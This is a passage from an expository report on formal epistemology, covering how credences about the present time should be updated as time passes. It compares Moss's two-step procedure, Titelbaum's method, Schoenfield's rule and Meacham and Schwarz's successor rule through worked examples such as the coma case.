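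The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies update rules partly by which propositions they match across times. Namjoong Kim's rule matches Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday with Wednesday's credence that it is raining today, which is natural when exactly one day has passed. Moss and Stalnaker match credences about the particular day, such as the credence that "it rains on that day". On their approach, Rip can keep his 0.7 even if he never knew the date.

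### A credence that nobody has to hold

Ana may never have the credences in the clock table. As soon as she asks herself what time it is, she can probably see how light it is outside or hear the traffic, and the provisional credence leaves out that evidence.

A prisoner invented by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius makes this clearer. A dictator has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to free you within a day or keep you in prison for three years. Your guards lock you in an empty cell at 6 p.m. and say that the light will go off a minute before midnight if you are staying, and will keep burning if you are going free. Spohn works the case out with numbers. He supposes that at 11 p.m. your sense of time alone would give you these credences:

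| 9 p.m. | 10 p.m. | 11 p.m. | Midnight | 1 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

Your credence in being freed would still be 1/2, since your sense of time is no evidence about the coin. You never have exactly these provisional credences, because you have been watching the light all evening, but you can still use them as a step in the calculation. When Spohn also takes the burning light into account, your credence in being freed rises to 3/5.

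Spohn calls the division into two steps artificial, because in practice we are always keeping track of time and learning from experience simultaneously. He keeps it anyway, and puts the passage of time before the evidence because experience corrects our sense of time. If you looked at a reliable clock and only then allowed for your uncertainty about how much time had passed, you would bring back the uncertainty that the clock had just removed.

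The line between the sense of time and other evidence is also hard to draw. If Ana picks up her cup and finds the coffee cold, that is clearly new evidence. But if her legs feel stiff from sitting, she could treat the stiffness as part of her sense that a long time has passed, or leave it out of the provisional credence and update on it afterwards. Either seems acceptable as long as she doesn't count it twice.

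### New possibilities at each update

The clock table conflicts with Moss's claim about proxies if its worlds are complete possible worlds. Two of its rows have the same world w, in which Ana looked at 3:00, but different present times. Some of her self-locating beliefs would then have no proxy, as with the two gods.

A footnote in her paper acknowledges that over time a person's de dicto beliefs concern an increasingly fine-grained set of possibilities. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, which reconstructs the procedure step by step, takes this to mean that the believer splits an old possibility whenever it has become compatible with more than one present time. Ana would split the possibility that she looked at 3:00 into two:

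- She looks at 3:00 and next wonders about the time at 3:05.
- She looks at 3:00 and next wonders about the time at 3:06.

Each of these propositions is de dicto and gets credence 0.1. Her credence in the old proposition that she looked at 3:00 is still 0.2. So her credence stays fixed in every de dicto proposition she was already distinguishing. Her present sense of elapsed time determines her credences in the finer propositions.

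The procedure can therefore handle a case that conditionalization cannot. In Titelbaum's example, Roger is certain on 4 July of the date and that he will go through a particular series of awakenings. When he wakes, he doesn't know which day it is. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* points out that this needn't involve memory loss, because it may be his first awakening. Conditionalization can only remove possibilities, and Roger now has more than before. Moss's first step can split what he was certain of according to which day it now is.

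The number of possibilities can grow quickly. At 11 p.m., Spohn's prisoner considers five different times possible. If he later thinks that one, two or three more hours may have passed, he must track fifteen combinations. A real person would presumably forget most of these distinctions once they stopped mattering, but the first step includes no way to merge possibilities again.

### Where the elapsed-time credences come from

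*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* objects that Moss doesn't say how to define the conditional credences written here as P_now(t | w), and calls her account of them "mysterious". The objection seems fair. In ordinary conditionalization, the old credences and the evidence completely determine the new credences. Here, two people who perfectly recall the same earlier credences and follow the procedure could still reach different provisional credences because their senses of time differ.

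Spohn would accept that result. The only rational constraint he places on how much time the later self thinks has passed is that she not think time has run backwards. A poor sense of time, like poor eyesight, is not irrational in itself, though someone who has one would do well to look at a watch often. This is plausible for a bare feeling that about an hour has gone by, but less so when people have good reasons to distrust the feeling, as Ana does when she knows she is drowsy.

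*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* proposes to get the missing credences from a prior, a single assignment of probabilities to all centred worlds, which the believer keeps throughout her life. At each moment, she conditionalizes this prior on all the evidence she then has. The paper recovers Moss's procedure as a special case by assuming that the believer never leaves open two centres in the same world and that her prior gives equal probability to all the centres within any one world. Moving from one centre to another then doesn't change a world's credence, so de dicto credences stay fixed. In the clock case, the worlds in which Ana next wonders about the time at 3:05 get the same credence as those in which she next wonders at 3:06, because her prior gives them equal probability.

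But the prior then covers those finer possibilities from the start. When Ana looked at the clock, she already had credences about how many minutes would pass before she next wondered about the time. If her feeling about the interval later disagrees with them, Schwarz argues from the case of a patient waking from a coma that she should follow those credences rather than the feeling.

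## Step two: conditionalizing on new evidence

Ana's provisional credence leaves out everything she can now see, hear or read, and the second step brings it back in. She conditionalizes the provisional credence on her newly learned evidence, which is whatever she now knows that neither recall nor her sense of elapsed time supplied. If E is all of that evidence, her new credence in a proposition A is

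New(A) = H(A & E) / H(E), provided that H(E) > 0.

This is the rule Ana used for the rain and the football, with her provisional credence H in place of her old credences. Both A and E can be self-locating. E might be "the station clock shows 3:30". Conditionalizing her old credences on this caused a problem because they were about the time when she looked at her watch. Using H avoids the problem because H is about what time it might be now.

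The condition that H(E) is above 0 still matters. If Rip Van Winkle is certain when he wakes that he has slept for one night, then his provisional credence that twenty years have passed is 0. When the villagers tell him the year, he has to divide by zero, just as Ana did at the station. The procedure can correct a person's bad sense of time only if they gave some credence to having misjudged it.

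### Why the old credences won't do

In an example from Moss, you start with credence 1/4 that it is Thursday, 1/4 that it is Friday and 1/2 that it is Saturday. You know that exactly one day passes, and you then learn that it is not Sunday.

| | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier credence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Provisional credence | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
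| After learning that it is not Sunday | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first step shifts each credence forward by a day. The second sets your credence in Sunday to zero and doubles the other two, so you end up with credence 1/2 in Friday and 1/2 in Saturday.

If you skip the first step and conditionalize your earlier credences, you get the wrong answer. "It is not Sunday" excludes nothing, because you gave Sunday no credence. You can also rule out Thursday, since a day ago it was already Thursday or later. That leaves 1/4 for Friday and 1/2 for Saturday, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. But the 1/2 was your credence that it was Saturday a day ago, and if it had been, today would be Sunday. You have just learned that it isn't, so you should have dropped that 1/2 instead of using it to favour Saturday.

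Doing the steps in the opposite order is worse. Conditionalizing the earlier credences on "it is not Sunday" changes nothing, and moving them forward by a day then gives you credence 1/2 in Sunday immediately after you learn that it is not Sunday.

Unlike the first step, the second can change your credences about the world. In the example, your credence that the day you remember was a Thursday stays at 1/4 through the first step and rises to 1/2 in the second.

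New evidence often stops short of certainty. Suppose that nobody tells you what day it is not, but you hear hammering from a building site, and this leaves you 90% confident that it isn't Sunday. You can then use Jeffrey's rule for the second step:

New(A) = 0.9 × H(A | not Sunday) + 0.1 × H(A | Sunday).

This gives 0.45 each for Friday and Saturday, and 0.1 for Sunday. The 0.9 is your credence in Friday or Saturday after hearing the hammering, so it already reflects your provisional credence of 1/2 in Sunday. Someone who had been nearly sure it was Sunday might hear the same hammering and end up well below 0.9. Jeffrey's rule can't lower an outdated certainty, but it doesn't have to here, because the first step has already accounted for the passing of time.

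### Titelbaum's method

Michael Titelbaum, in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008), keeps conditionalization but uses it only where no certainty has gone out of date, then carries the results over to beliefs about the present. His method has no separate step for elapsed time. He developed the approach in *Quitting Certainties* (2013), a book about agents who lose certainties. By 2016 there were so many competing rules that he opened a survey of them by asking readers to read it before proposing another, as the abstract on PhilArchive shows.

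In his main example, Olga wakes one morning to find her clock blinking "6 a.m." The blinking means the clock reset itself during the night, but she is certain it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

She can't conditionalize on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because at her first waking she was certain that this was false. Titelbaum's solution has three stages:

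1. Set aside every claim whose truth depends on when someone makes it, such as "it is now afternoon". This leaves claims like "the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon" and "the second time Olga wakes, the clock reads 2 p.m."
2. Olga has lost no certainty about these remaining claims, so conditionalize. Her credence that it is afternoon at her second waking should equal her earlier credence in this, given that the clock reads 2 p.m. at her second waking.
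3. At her second waking, she is certain that "it is now afternoon" has the same truth value as "the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon". So she gives it the same credence.

Suppose that as she fell asleep, she had credence 0.3 that she would next wake in the afternoon to a clock reading 2 p.m., and 0.1 that she would next wake before noon to the same reading (the numbers are this report's own). When she wakes and sees that reading, her credence that it is afternoon should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This seems right, because she would have given the same answer if she had asked herself before falling asleep how likely it was to be afternoon, given that she next woke to that reading.

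The second stage uses Titelbaum's Limited Conditionalization, which relates an agent's credences at two times only if, at the later time, she is still certain of everything she was certain of at the earlier one. The third stage uses his Proper Expansion Principle, which covers adding claims to an existing set. If at each time the agent is certain that every added claim has the same truth value as some claim in the original set, then any result about her credences that holds for the original set also holds for the larger one.

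Titelbaum uses a simpler case to show why adding such claims should do no harm. Marilynn knows that someone has thrown a fair die and that a loudspeaker will announce whether it came up odd or even. She hears "odd", so her credence that it came up 3 rises from 1/6 to 1/3. She also becomes certain that the announcement has been made, having earlier been certain that it hadn't, but she learns nothing further about the die from this. The principle gives the same result, because at each time she can match the extra claim with something trivially true or trivially false.

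The claims that Olga matches with one another closely resemble Moss's proxies. Both methods have trouble with someone who has no unchanging way to pick out the present. Olga can use "the second time I wake", but a person who can't tell one waking from another has no such expression. Titelbaum acknowledges this and develops another strategy for such cases, which he applies to Sleeping Beauty. Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, thinks the problem is far more common. In his view, rational agents should always give some credence to worlds in which a future moment is indistinguishable from the present one, so strictly speaking they never meet Titelbaum's condition. If he is right, they don't have Moss's proxies either.

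Schwarz also objects to picking out the present as "the time when I have this evidence". Let T be the theory that each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once. If T is true, you are bound to have your present experience at some time, and if T is false, you may never have it. So if all you learn is that you have this experience at some time, you should become more confident of T, and the same goes for each later experience. If you start with credence 0.01 in T, and each experience in turn had only a 0.1 chance of ever occurring if T is false, your credence in T after three experiences would be about 0.91.

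Schwarz is surely right that this would be absurd, but it seems to be a problem only for someone who has no better way to pick out the present. If you know that it is eight in the morning on 5 July, you have learned that you have this experience at that time, and T doesn't make that any more likely. Titelbaum tells us to prefer the results of a larger set of claims when a smaller set gives different results, so he can say you should use this more informative claim.

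### The same reasoning in the wrong direction

Titelbaum defends the Proper Expansion Principle partly by arguing that a word like "today" only gives the agent another way of saying what she could already say. If she is certain that Bruce Wayne is Batman, she learns nothing more about Batman by redescribing her evidence with the name "Bruce Wayne". Likewise, "today" is another name for 4 July on 4 July, and for 5 July a day later. He admits that "today" is a slightly odd synonym, and he doesn't want to rest too much on the comparison. He relies more on his method giving the right answers in cases where everyone agrees on the answers.

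Moss objects that this reasoning equally supports the wrong procedure. Titelbaum conditionalizes credences in unchanging claims and uses the results to work out credences about the present. But if "today" is just another name for 4 July, then "4 July" is just another name for today, so one could equally well conditionalize credences about the present and use the results to work out credences in unchanging claims.

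An example added here shows what goes wrong. Ana is certain that a museum opens every other day. On 4 July, her credence that it is open today is 0.8, and she learns nothing more about it overnight. On 5 July, her credence that it is open today should be 0.2, because it is open today if and only if it was closed yesterday.

| | Starting from "open on 4 July" | Starting from "open today" |
| --- | --- | --- |
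| Credence on 4 July | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same claim on 5 July, with nothing learned | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Resulting credence on 5 July that it is open today | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Resulting credence on 5 July that it was open on 4 July | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Limited Conditionalization allows both columns because Ana was never certain of either claim and so has lost no certainty. The Proper Expansion Principle also allows both. On 4 July the two claims have the same truth value, and on 5 July each has the same truth value as the other's negation, so whichever claim she starts from, she can find a match for the other. But the columns contradict each other, and the right-hand one is wrong.

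Titelbaum deals with a similar problem in his 2008 paper. He considers a weaker rule that blocks conditionalizing only when a claim goes from certainly true to certainly false, or the reverse. If we drop "the clock now reads 2 p.m." from the claims about Olga but keep "it is now afternoon", she conditionalizes under the weaker rule and keeps her early-morning certainty that it isn't afternoon. Limited Conditionalization avoids this because she has lost a certainty. But that doesn't help with the museum, where there was no certainty to lose. Preferring the larger set of claims doesn't help there either, because that set contains both claims and the principle carries both answers into it.

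So Moss's objection seems to succeed against the principle as Titelbaum stated it in 2008. It doesn't show that he is wrong about Olga, since he removes every claim about the present before he conditionalizes. He could make this practice a requirement, and conditionalize only sets of claims whose truth values the agent is certain will not change between the two times. This would exclude the right-hand column without changing his answer about Olga.

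Titelbaum would still need a reason for the requirement. Moss and Spohn's reason is that the mere passing of time is no evidence about what the world is like. Titelbaum can't use this reason in full generality, because he rejects a closely related claim that he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, according to which someone who learns only self-locating information should never change her credence in anything that isn't self-locating. He argues that Sleeping Beauty is a counterexample. But he could defend the requirement as he defends the rest of his framework, by its results in cases with agreed answers, such as the museum. The repaired method would then rely on the same contrast between changing and unchanging claims as Moss's, with a different justification.

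### Hunger and clocks

Moss's procedure, unlike Titelbaum's, requires a distinction between sensing that time has passed and learning something. Moss takes this distinction as primitive.

Sometimes it makes no difference whether we count something as a person's sense of time or as evidence. Titelbaum imagines someone alone at home in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. As each scene comes up, she knows how much time has passed. She was already certain that the scene was coming, so she learns nothing about the world from it either way.

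Hunger is different. Suppose Ana ate an unfamiliar dish for lunch. She has credence 0.5 that it was a light meal and 0.5 that it was a filling one, and whichever it was, she thinks it equally likely that one hour or three hours have passed since. She now notices that she is hungry. The chance of this depends on both questions:

| Chance that Ana is hungry by now | One hour since lunch | Three hours since lunch |
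| --- | --- | --- |
| Light meal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filling meal | 0 | 0.5 |

She first treats her hunger as evidence. Each of the four possibilities starts at 0.25. She multiplies each by its chance in the table, which gives 0.125 and 0.25 for the light meal, and 0 and 0.125 for the filling one. These add up to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5, she gets credence 0.75 that the meal was light and 0.75 that three hours have passed.

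If we now treat hunger as part of her sense of elapsed time, the first step doesn't change her credences about the meal, so her credence that it was light is still 0.5. If the meal was light, her hunger makes three hours twice as likely as one. If it was filling, she would be hungry only after three hours. Her credence that three hours have passed is therefore 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.83.

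| | Light meal | Three hours since lunch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger as new evidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hunger as sense of elapsed time | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The first answer is better because hunger is a reason to think the meal was light, and the second answer leaves that out. If the stiffness in Ana's legs bears only on how long she has been sitting, she can either include it in her prior or treat it as new evidence, as long as she doesn't count it twice. If she is also wondering whether she is coming down with flu, she should treat it as new evidence.

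This suggests that something can safely go into the first step only if it bears on how much time has passed and on nothing else she is unsure about. A glance at a clock doesn't qualify, because the reading also bears on whether the clock is accurate. This fits the ordinary view that we learn something by looking at a clock.

The test may be too strict for Moss, though. Suppose Ana feels that an hour has passed, and she knows that time drags when she has a fever. Then even this feeling is evidence about whether she has a fever. If almost any feeling can be evidence about something in the world, a separate sense of time may add very little, and some philosophers treat all information about the time as evidence. Moss can reply that people usually have no such suspicions about their sense of time. But when they do, the procedure can give two different answers, and a primitive distinction gives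 them no basis for choosing between them.

### Updating on having learned something

In the formula for the second step, E is what Ana has learned. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that on learning X, one should conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned X, because this maximizes expected accuracy (roughly, how close one can expect one's credences to come to the truth).

Conditionalizing on X can give a different result from conditionalizing on having learned X if you might not have learned X even though it was true. In the mermaid case, suppose a porter (added here) tells you that it isn't Sunday. You know that he always says this on Fridays, but that on Saturdays he is just as likely to say "it is the weekend". If you conditionalize on "it is not Sunday", you are evenly divided between Friday and Saturday. But you were twice as likely to hear the remark on a Friday, so you should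 have credence 2/3 in Friday and 1/3 in Saturday. You get these credences by conditionalizing on having learned from the porter that it isn't Sunday.

Schoenfield also proposed her rule as a solution to the problem of self-locating beliefs. Darren Bradley argues in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning* that the rule doesn't solve the problem, whether or not the proposition that one has learned X is itself self-locating.

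Suppose the new evidence is self-locating. Someone who was certain that it was Sunday learns that it is Monday, and conditionalizes on "I learn today that today is Monday". This entails that today is Monday, but nothing has removed her belief that today is Sunday. Bradley says that she absurdly ends up believing both. The formula for conditionalization doesn't help, because she would have to divide by zero.

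If the proposition Beauty conditionalizes on is not self-locating, it leaves out too much. Bradley uses one of Schoenfield's own examples. Beauty will wake ten times, and each time she will meet either a fairy or a demon and then forget the waking. If she was blessed at birth, she will meet a fairy at nine wakings and a demon at one, and if she was cursed, the numbers are reversed. She starts with credence 0.5 in each possibility. When she wakes and meets a fairy, she should become more confident that she was blessed. But she was already certain that she would learn at some waking that she was meeting a fairy, since this happens at least once either way, so conditionalizing on that proposition leaves her credence at 0.5.

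To avoid this problem, a referee suggested that when Beauty wakes, she could name the present time "t" before she knows whom she will meet. Her credence that she was blessed, given that she meets a fairy at t, is then 0.9. Bradley replies that no meaning of "t" would let her conditionalize her Sunday credences. If "t" means "this day", then on Sunday it refers to Sunday, and meeting a fairy on Sunday would not be evidence about whether she was blessed. If it means whatever day she meets a fairy, then she was already certain that she meets a fairy at t. He grants that the suggestion works within a single day, between waking and meeting the fairy, because no self-locating proposition changes its truth value in between. But it lacks a theory of how beliefs should change from one day to the next.

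Suppose that in the first step, Beauty divides her provisional credence of 0.5 that she was blessed evenly over the ten days, and does the same with her 0.5 credence that she was cursed. She then has a credence of 0.45 that she was blessed and today is a fairy day, and 0.05 that she was cursed and today is a fairy day. When she conditionalizes on "I am meeting a fairy today", her credence that she was blessed becomes 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

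This also answers the first half of Bradley's dilemma. He is right that Schoenfield's rule can't replace a rule for updating beliefs as time passes. But once the first step has removed Ana's outdated belief that it is Sunday, she can conditionalize on "I have just learned that it is Monday" without contradiction. So Schoenfield's proposal still looks useful as an account of what E should be in the second step. Bradley suspects that she claimed too much for it because she built on Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument for conditionalization, which did not consider self-locating evidence.

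### From the sense organ to the believer

Schwarz (2026) argues in *Integrating centred information* that information from the senses, such as what Ana learns when she sees the station clock, is always centred. When he looks at a wall, his visual system gives him something like "there is a red wall about a metre ahead". If he were unsure of the date or his name, he couldn't learn them by looking at the wall, because the light-sensitive cells in the eye respond in the same way wherever and whenever light reaches them.

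Schwarz thinks that even if beliefs are centred as well, a person cannot simply conditionalize on what her senses deliver, because the information is centred on the sense organ and the belief is centred on the person. If you hold a pencil close to your face, the visual information is something like "pencil about 5 cm ahead", but you come to believe that there is a pencil about 5 cm in front of your eyes.

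The difference is small and easy to miss in ordinary life, so Schwarz makes it larger with an example in which someone removes your eyes, puts them somewhere else and connects them to your brain by radio. If they now send "red wall ahead", you shouldn't conclude that a red wall is ahead of you. If your left eye is facing a red wall and your right eye is facing a snowy mountain, you shouldn't combine the two into one scene. One eye might also be behind a material that light takes years to cross, so it would show you how things were years ago.

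These cases are far-fetched, but real nervous systems face a mild form of the same problem. Our two eyes are in slightly different places, and we hear thunder after we see the lightning that caused it. The delay matters for beliefs about when something happened. If Ana hears thunder ten seconds after a flash and conditionalizes on "the lightning is striking now", she gets the time of the strike wrong because she hasn't allowed for how long the sound took to reach her. So the second step can also involve a judgement about elapsed time, as part of working out what she has learned.

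Schwarz compares this with conversation. Just as B had to work out where A was before she could use A's shout about the mine, a believer has to know how she is related to her eye. One response to the problem in conversation is that what people pass on is uncentred, but Schwarz finds this response very unappealing for the senses. This means that the evidence has to be about the believer by the time she conditionalizes on it. Schwarz's point doesn't directly threaten Moss, who needs uncentred propositions to carry memories forward but can let the evidence in the second step be centred.

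Schwarz has a simple solution for a creature with one eye. When the eye sends the signal "red wall ahead", the creature rules out every possibility in which there is no red wall ahead of its eye. If it doesn't know that it has an eye, it can rule out the possibilities in which there is no red wall ahead of any place from which it receives sensory input. The solution works whether or not the creature thinks of the eye as part of itself.

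If the creature has several sense organs, it also has to know which one the information came from. Each belief could have a separate "you are here" marker for each organ, so that information from the left eye rules out possibilities according to what is ahead of the left eye's marker. But standard Bayesian epistemology and decision theory use a single centre, and Schwarz would like to keep it. He tentatively suggests that each channel might instead carry a tag, perhaps a distinctive way that information from that organ feels, so that the creature can update on "red wall ahead of organ A". He thinks that working this out would take a more exact account of what the senses deliver.

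## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge the elapsed time

In Moss's first step, Ana goes by how much time she now thinks has passed. But she may also have had a view beforehand. When she lies down for a nap, she probably has some idea how long she will sleep. Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Schwarz arrived at a rule that relies on such earlier expectations. On their rule, her later sense of how much time has passed is one more piece of evidence, like what she sees out of the window.

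### Moving each possibility to the next update

The rule uses the idea of an epistemic successor, which is the next point in an agent's history at which she updates her beliefs. A centred world settles everything that will happen in it, including when the individual at its centre will next learn something. So each centred world that Ana leaves open normally has one definite successor. Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, combines two operations:

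1. Move the credence of each centred world to its successor.
2. Conditionalize on all the new evidence, including any feeling about how much time has passed.

If +A is the proposition that A will be true at the next update, the rule is

Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(+A | +E), provided that Cr_old(+E) > 0.

Meacham reaches the same formula by amending conditionalization. If Ana's earlier self believed that it would be 3:00 at the next update, then at that update she should believe it is 3:00. She shouldn't go on believing "it is 2:00" just because her earlier self believed it.

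Suppose Ana lies down at 2:00, certain of the time. She has credence 0.6 that she will wake at 3:00 and 0.4 that she will wake at 5:00. It is sure to be light at 3:00, but there is only an even chance of light at 5:00. She wakes and sees that it is light.

| When she next wakes | Credence at 2:00 | Chance that it is light then | Credence at 2:00 in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3:00 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
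| 5:00 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Her credence that it is now 3:00 should be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The rule can raise her credence in "it is 3:00" from 0 because it starts from her 0.6 credence that she would next wake at 3:00.

This is close to Titelbaum's treatment of Olga and her blinking clock. Olga needed an expression such as "the second time I wake" to identify the later moment. The successor rule doesn't require one, because each centred world already determines which moment comes next.

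The rule also handles tensed beliefs that change only because time passes. In one of Meacham's examples, someone watching an accurate clock is sure that Mount St Helens will erupt either now or a moment from now, and thinks the two equally likely. Her credence that it has erupted is 0.5. The rule raises it to 1 a moment later, as it should, although she has learned nothing about the volcano. The rule also handles possibilities that have no successor. Suppose someone will die before the next update if a coin lands tails. The rule eliminates the tails possibilities, so she is certain of heads if she finds herself alive.

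The successor has to be the next update at which relevant information arrives. If Ana learns something important at 2:30, she can't update her 2:00 credences at 3:00 by conditionalizing only on what she sees then, because she would lose what she learned at 2:30. She has to apply the rule at 2:30 and again at 3:00. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, points out that engineers and computer scientists had long used something like this two-stage process before he and Meacham brought it into philosophy.

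### Waking from a coma

Under what Schwarz calls a "pushing" rule, the earlier belief state determines how far forward each possibility moves. Under a "pulling" rule, the later self first judges how much time has passed and then moves the earlier credences forward by that amount.

If the later self is unsure about the interval, she adds up the ways in which it could now be time t in world w, as in the earlier example of someone unsure of a date in June. In symbols, her credence after the shift is

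Shifted(w, t) = the sum, over all intervals i, of Cr_old(w, t − i) × P(i),

where t − i is the earlier time and P(i) is her credence that the interval i has passed since. If she was certain that it was Sunday, and now gives 0.8 to one day having passed and 0.2 to two, she gets 0.8 for Monday and 0.2 for Tuesday. (The formula in Schwarz's post has a slip that puts t where t − i should be. That would give Monday a credence of 0, but his own example agrees with the version here.)

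Schwarz objects to pulling with a medical case. Doctors are about to put you into a coma. You are 90% confident that they will wake you after a week and 10% confident that they will wake you after a day. You know that your sense of time doesn't work in comas, and that you will wake feeling that only a day or two has passed, however long it has been. You then wake with this feeling and no other evidence about the date. Schwarz thinks you should ignore the feeling and remain 90% confident that you were in the coma for a week.

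Suppose that, going by your sense of time alone, you would have credence 0.9 that one day has passed, 0.05 that two have, and 0.01 that a week has, with the other 0.04 spread over other intervals. If you pull your earlier credences forward by these amounts, you get:

| | One day has passed | Two days | A week | Other intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week's coma | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
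| Day's coma | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

You now conditionalize on having just woken, which is true only if the time that has passed equals the length of the coma. That leaves 0.009 for a week-long coma and 0.09 for a day-long one. Your credence in the week-long coma is therefore 0.009 / 0.099, or about 0.09, even though 0.9 seemed right.

The calculation goes wrong because it counts your being awake as strong evidence that the coma was short. That would be right if a visitor had come to your bed at a time chosen in advance, probably a day after the coma began, and found you awake. But nobody chose this moment independently of your waking. You were going to wake up at some point and wonder how long you had slept, whichever coma you had.

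The pushing rule moves your 0.9 credence to having woken after a week and your 0.1 credence to having woken after a day. You then conditionalize on having woken with the feeling that a day or two has passed. You were certain to have this feeling either way, so your credences don't change.

A pushing rule can still take the sense of time into account, giving it as much weight as your earlier self thought it should have. Suppose your earlier self thought you would be sure to have the feeling after a day's coma but would have it only half the time after a week's. You then multiply your 0.9 credence in the week by 0.5 and your 0.1 credence in the day by 1, which gives 0.45 and 0.1, so your credence in the week falls to about 0.82.

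Schwarz says that the coma is only a dramatic version of something that happens all the time, because people often expect something to take a different amount of time than it later seems to have taken. An example added for this report shows that this claim needs qualifying. Ana sits down with a book, 90% confident that she will next look up after forty minutes and 10% confident that it will be after ten. When she looks up, it feels as if ten minutes have passed. She would have this feeling 80% of the time after ten minutes and 20% of the time after forty.

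On the pushing rule, she compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for forty minutes with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for ten, which gives her a credence of about 0.69 in forty minutes. If she instead uses a pulling rule with P(forty) = 0.2 and P(ten) = 0.8, and then conditionalizes on having just looked up, the multiplication and the answer are the same. So pulling can give the right result even when her feeling and her expectations conflict.

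Pulling works here because Ana's values for P(i) are proportional to how likely the feeling was after each interval. In the coma case they aren't, because you were certain to have the feeling after either interval but gave one ninety times the credence of the other. Pulling also fails if Ana has already weighed the feeling against her expectations to reach P(i). Suppose she settled on 0.69 for forty minutes this way. If she now uses 0.69 as P(forty), she counts her earlier 0.9 twice and ends up at about 0.95. A later self who uses a pulling rule must therefore keep her expectations out of her judgement of the interval, but also know how far to trust the feeling itself.

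### Whether the coma case counts against Moss

Schwarz's post doesn't name anyone who holds a pulling rule; this report applies the idea to Moss. Her procedure looks like a pulling rule because the later self supplies the credences about elapsed time. But in her formula, H(w, t) = Cr_old(w) × P_now(t | w), these credences are conditional on each world, which leaves two ways to treat the coma.

Suppose first that P_now already reflects the fact that you have just woken. If the coma lasts a week, you have just woken only if a week has passed, so P_now assigns 1 to a week. If it lasts a day, P_now assigns 1 to a day for the same reason. Your provisional credences are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the week and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the day, and there is no further evidence to change them.

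Now suppose that P_now comes only from your sense of elapsed time, so that it has the same values in every world, and that having woken is something you newly learn in the second step. The provisional credences are then those in the coma table above, and the error returns in full:

| | Week's coma | Day's coma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier credence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Final credence if P_now reflects having just woken | 0.9 | 0.1 |
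| Final credence if having woken is newly learned | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In both versions, the first step leaves your credence in a week's coma (the sum of the top row of the coma table) at 0.9, as Moss requires for de dicto propositions. The problem arises in the second step, when you conditionalize on being awake.

It isn't obvious which version Moss should accept. Her comparison with a black box, in which you have only your memories and a sense of elapsed time, suggests that waking up is evidence from outside the box and belongs in the second step. But she lets the later self's view of the interval vary from world to world. It would also be odd to think "if the coma lasted a week, probably only a day has passed" when you know you have only just woken up.

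The earlier case of Ana's hunger suggested that something can safely go into the first step only if it bears on how much time has passed and on nothing else the person is unsure about. The fact that you have just woken passes this test. You were certain to wake after either coma, so waking doesn't favour either one, but it does settle how much time has passed in each. A feeling that a day has passed would usually fail, because it would also be evidence about how long the doctors kept you under. So the waking should go into the first step and the feeling into the second, which is the reverse of what the labels "sense of elapsed time" and "newly learned" suggest.

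If Moss sorts the information in this way, her procedure and the successor rule agree. If Ana's worlds are described in enough detail to determine when she will next update, P_now assigns 1 to that time and 0 to every other time. H(w, t) therefore equals Cr_old(w) when t is the time of her next update in w, and 0 otherwise. Meacham and Schwarz shift credence to the next update in the same way.

Moss's first step still differs from the successor rule in that it works even when the earlier self had no view about the interval. When Ana looked at the slow clock, she may never have considered when she would next wonder about the time. Moss lets her use her later sense of elapsed time to divide up possibilities she hadn't distinguished. The successor rule requires her to have a credence in each of them in advance, and credences about what she would feel at each time. Few people have such detailed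 expectations, though a defender of the rule could reply that it is for ideal agents, or that Ana was at least disposed to bet one way or the other.

The coma case shows that if Ana had an earlier view about how long the coma would last, she should start from it. Moss's own principle supports this, because "The coma lasts a week" is a de dicto proposition, and the passing of time is no reason to change one's mind about it. If Ana had no earlier view, the case is not an objection to Moss, because her feeling about how much time has passed has nothing to override.

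### How an earlier self differs from an expert

Schwarz suspects that pulling rules are popular because philosophers imagine updating from the point of view of the later self. This self has a record of some old credences, knows that they are out of date, and tries to find out by how much. She is like someone who wants to adopt an expert's opinions and so needs to know where she is in relation to the expert, just as the person in the queue had to know that she was behind the speaker.

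Schwarz points out that this causes problems when the expert also has opinions about where you are. Suppose you seem to be ten metres north of her, but she is confident that nobody is there. If you adopt her credences and shift them ten metres north, most of your credence goes to places where there is no person. You can rule these out because you know that you are a person, but doing so distorts her opinion about your position, just as pulling distorted your opinion about the coma.

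Some distortion of this kind is probably unavoidable with an expert. She may have firm views about a person ten metres to the north, but they don't help you unless you can recognise yourself as that person. To do that, you need independent information about where you are, which may conflict with what she thinks.

Schwarz argues that the later self can use her previous credences without first working out whose they were or how long ago she had them. A rule for updating describes how one belief state develops into the next, so the credences it starts from are by definition the ones she had at the previous update, not a record that she comes across and has to connect to herself.

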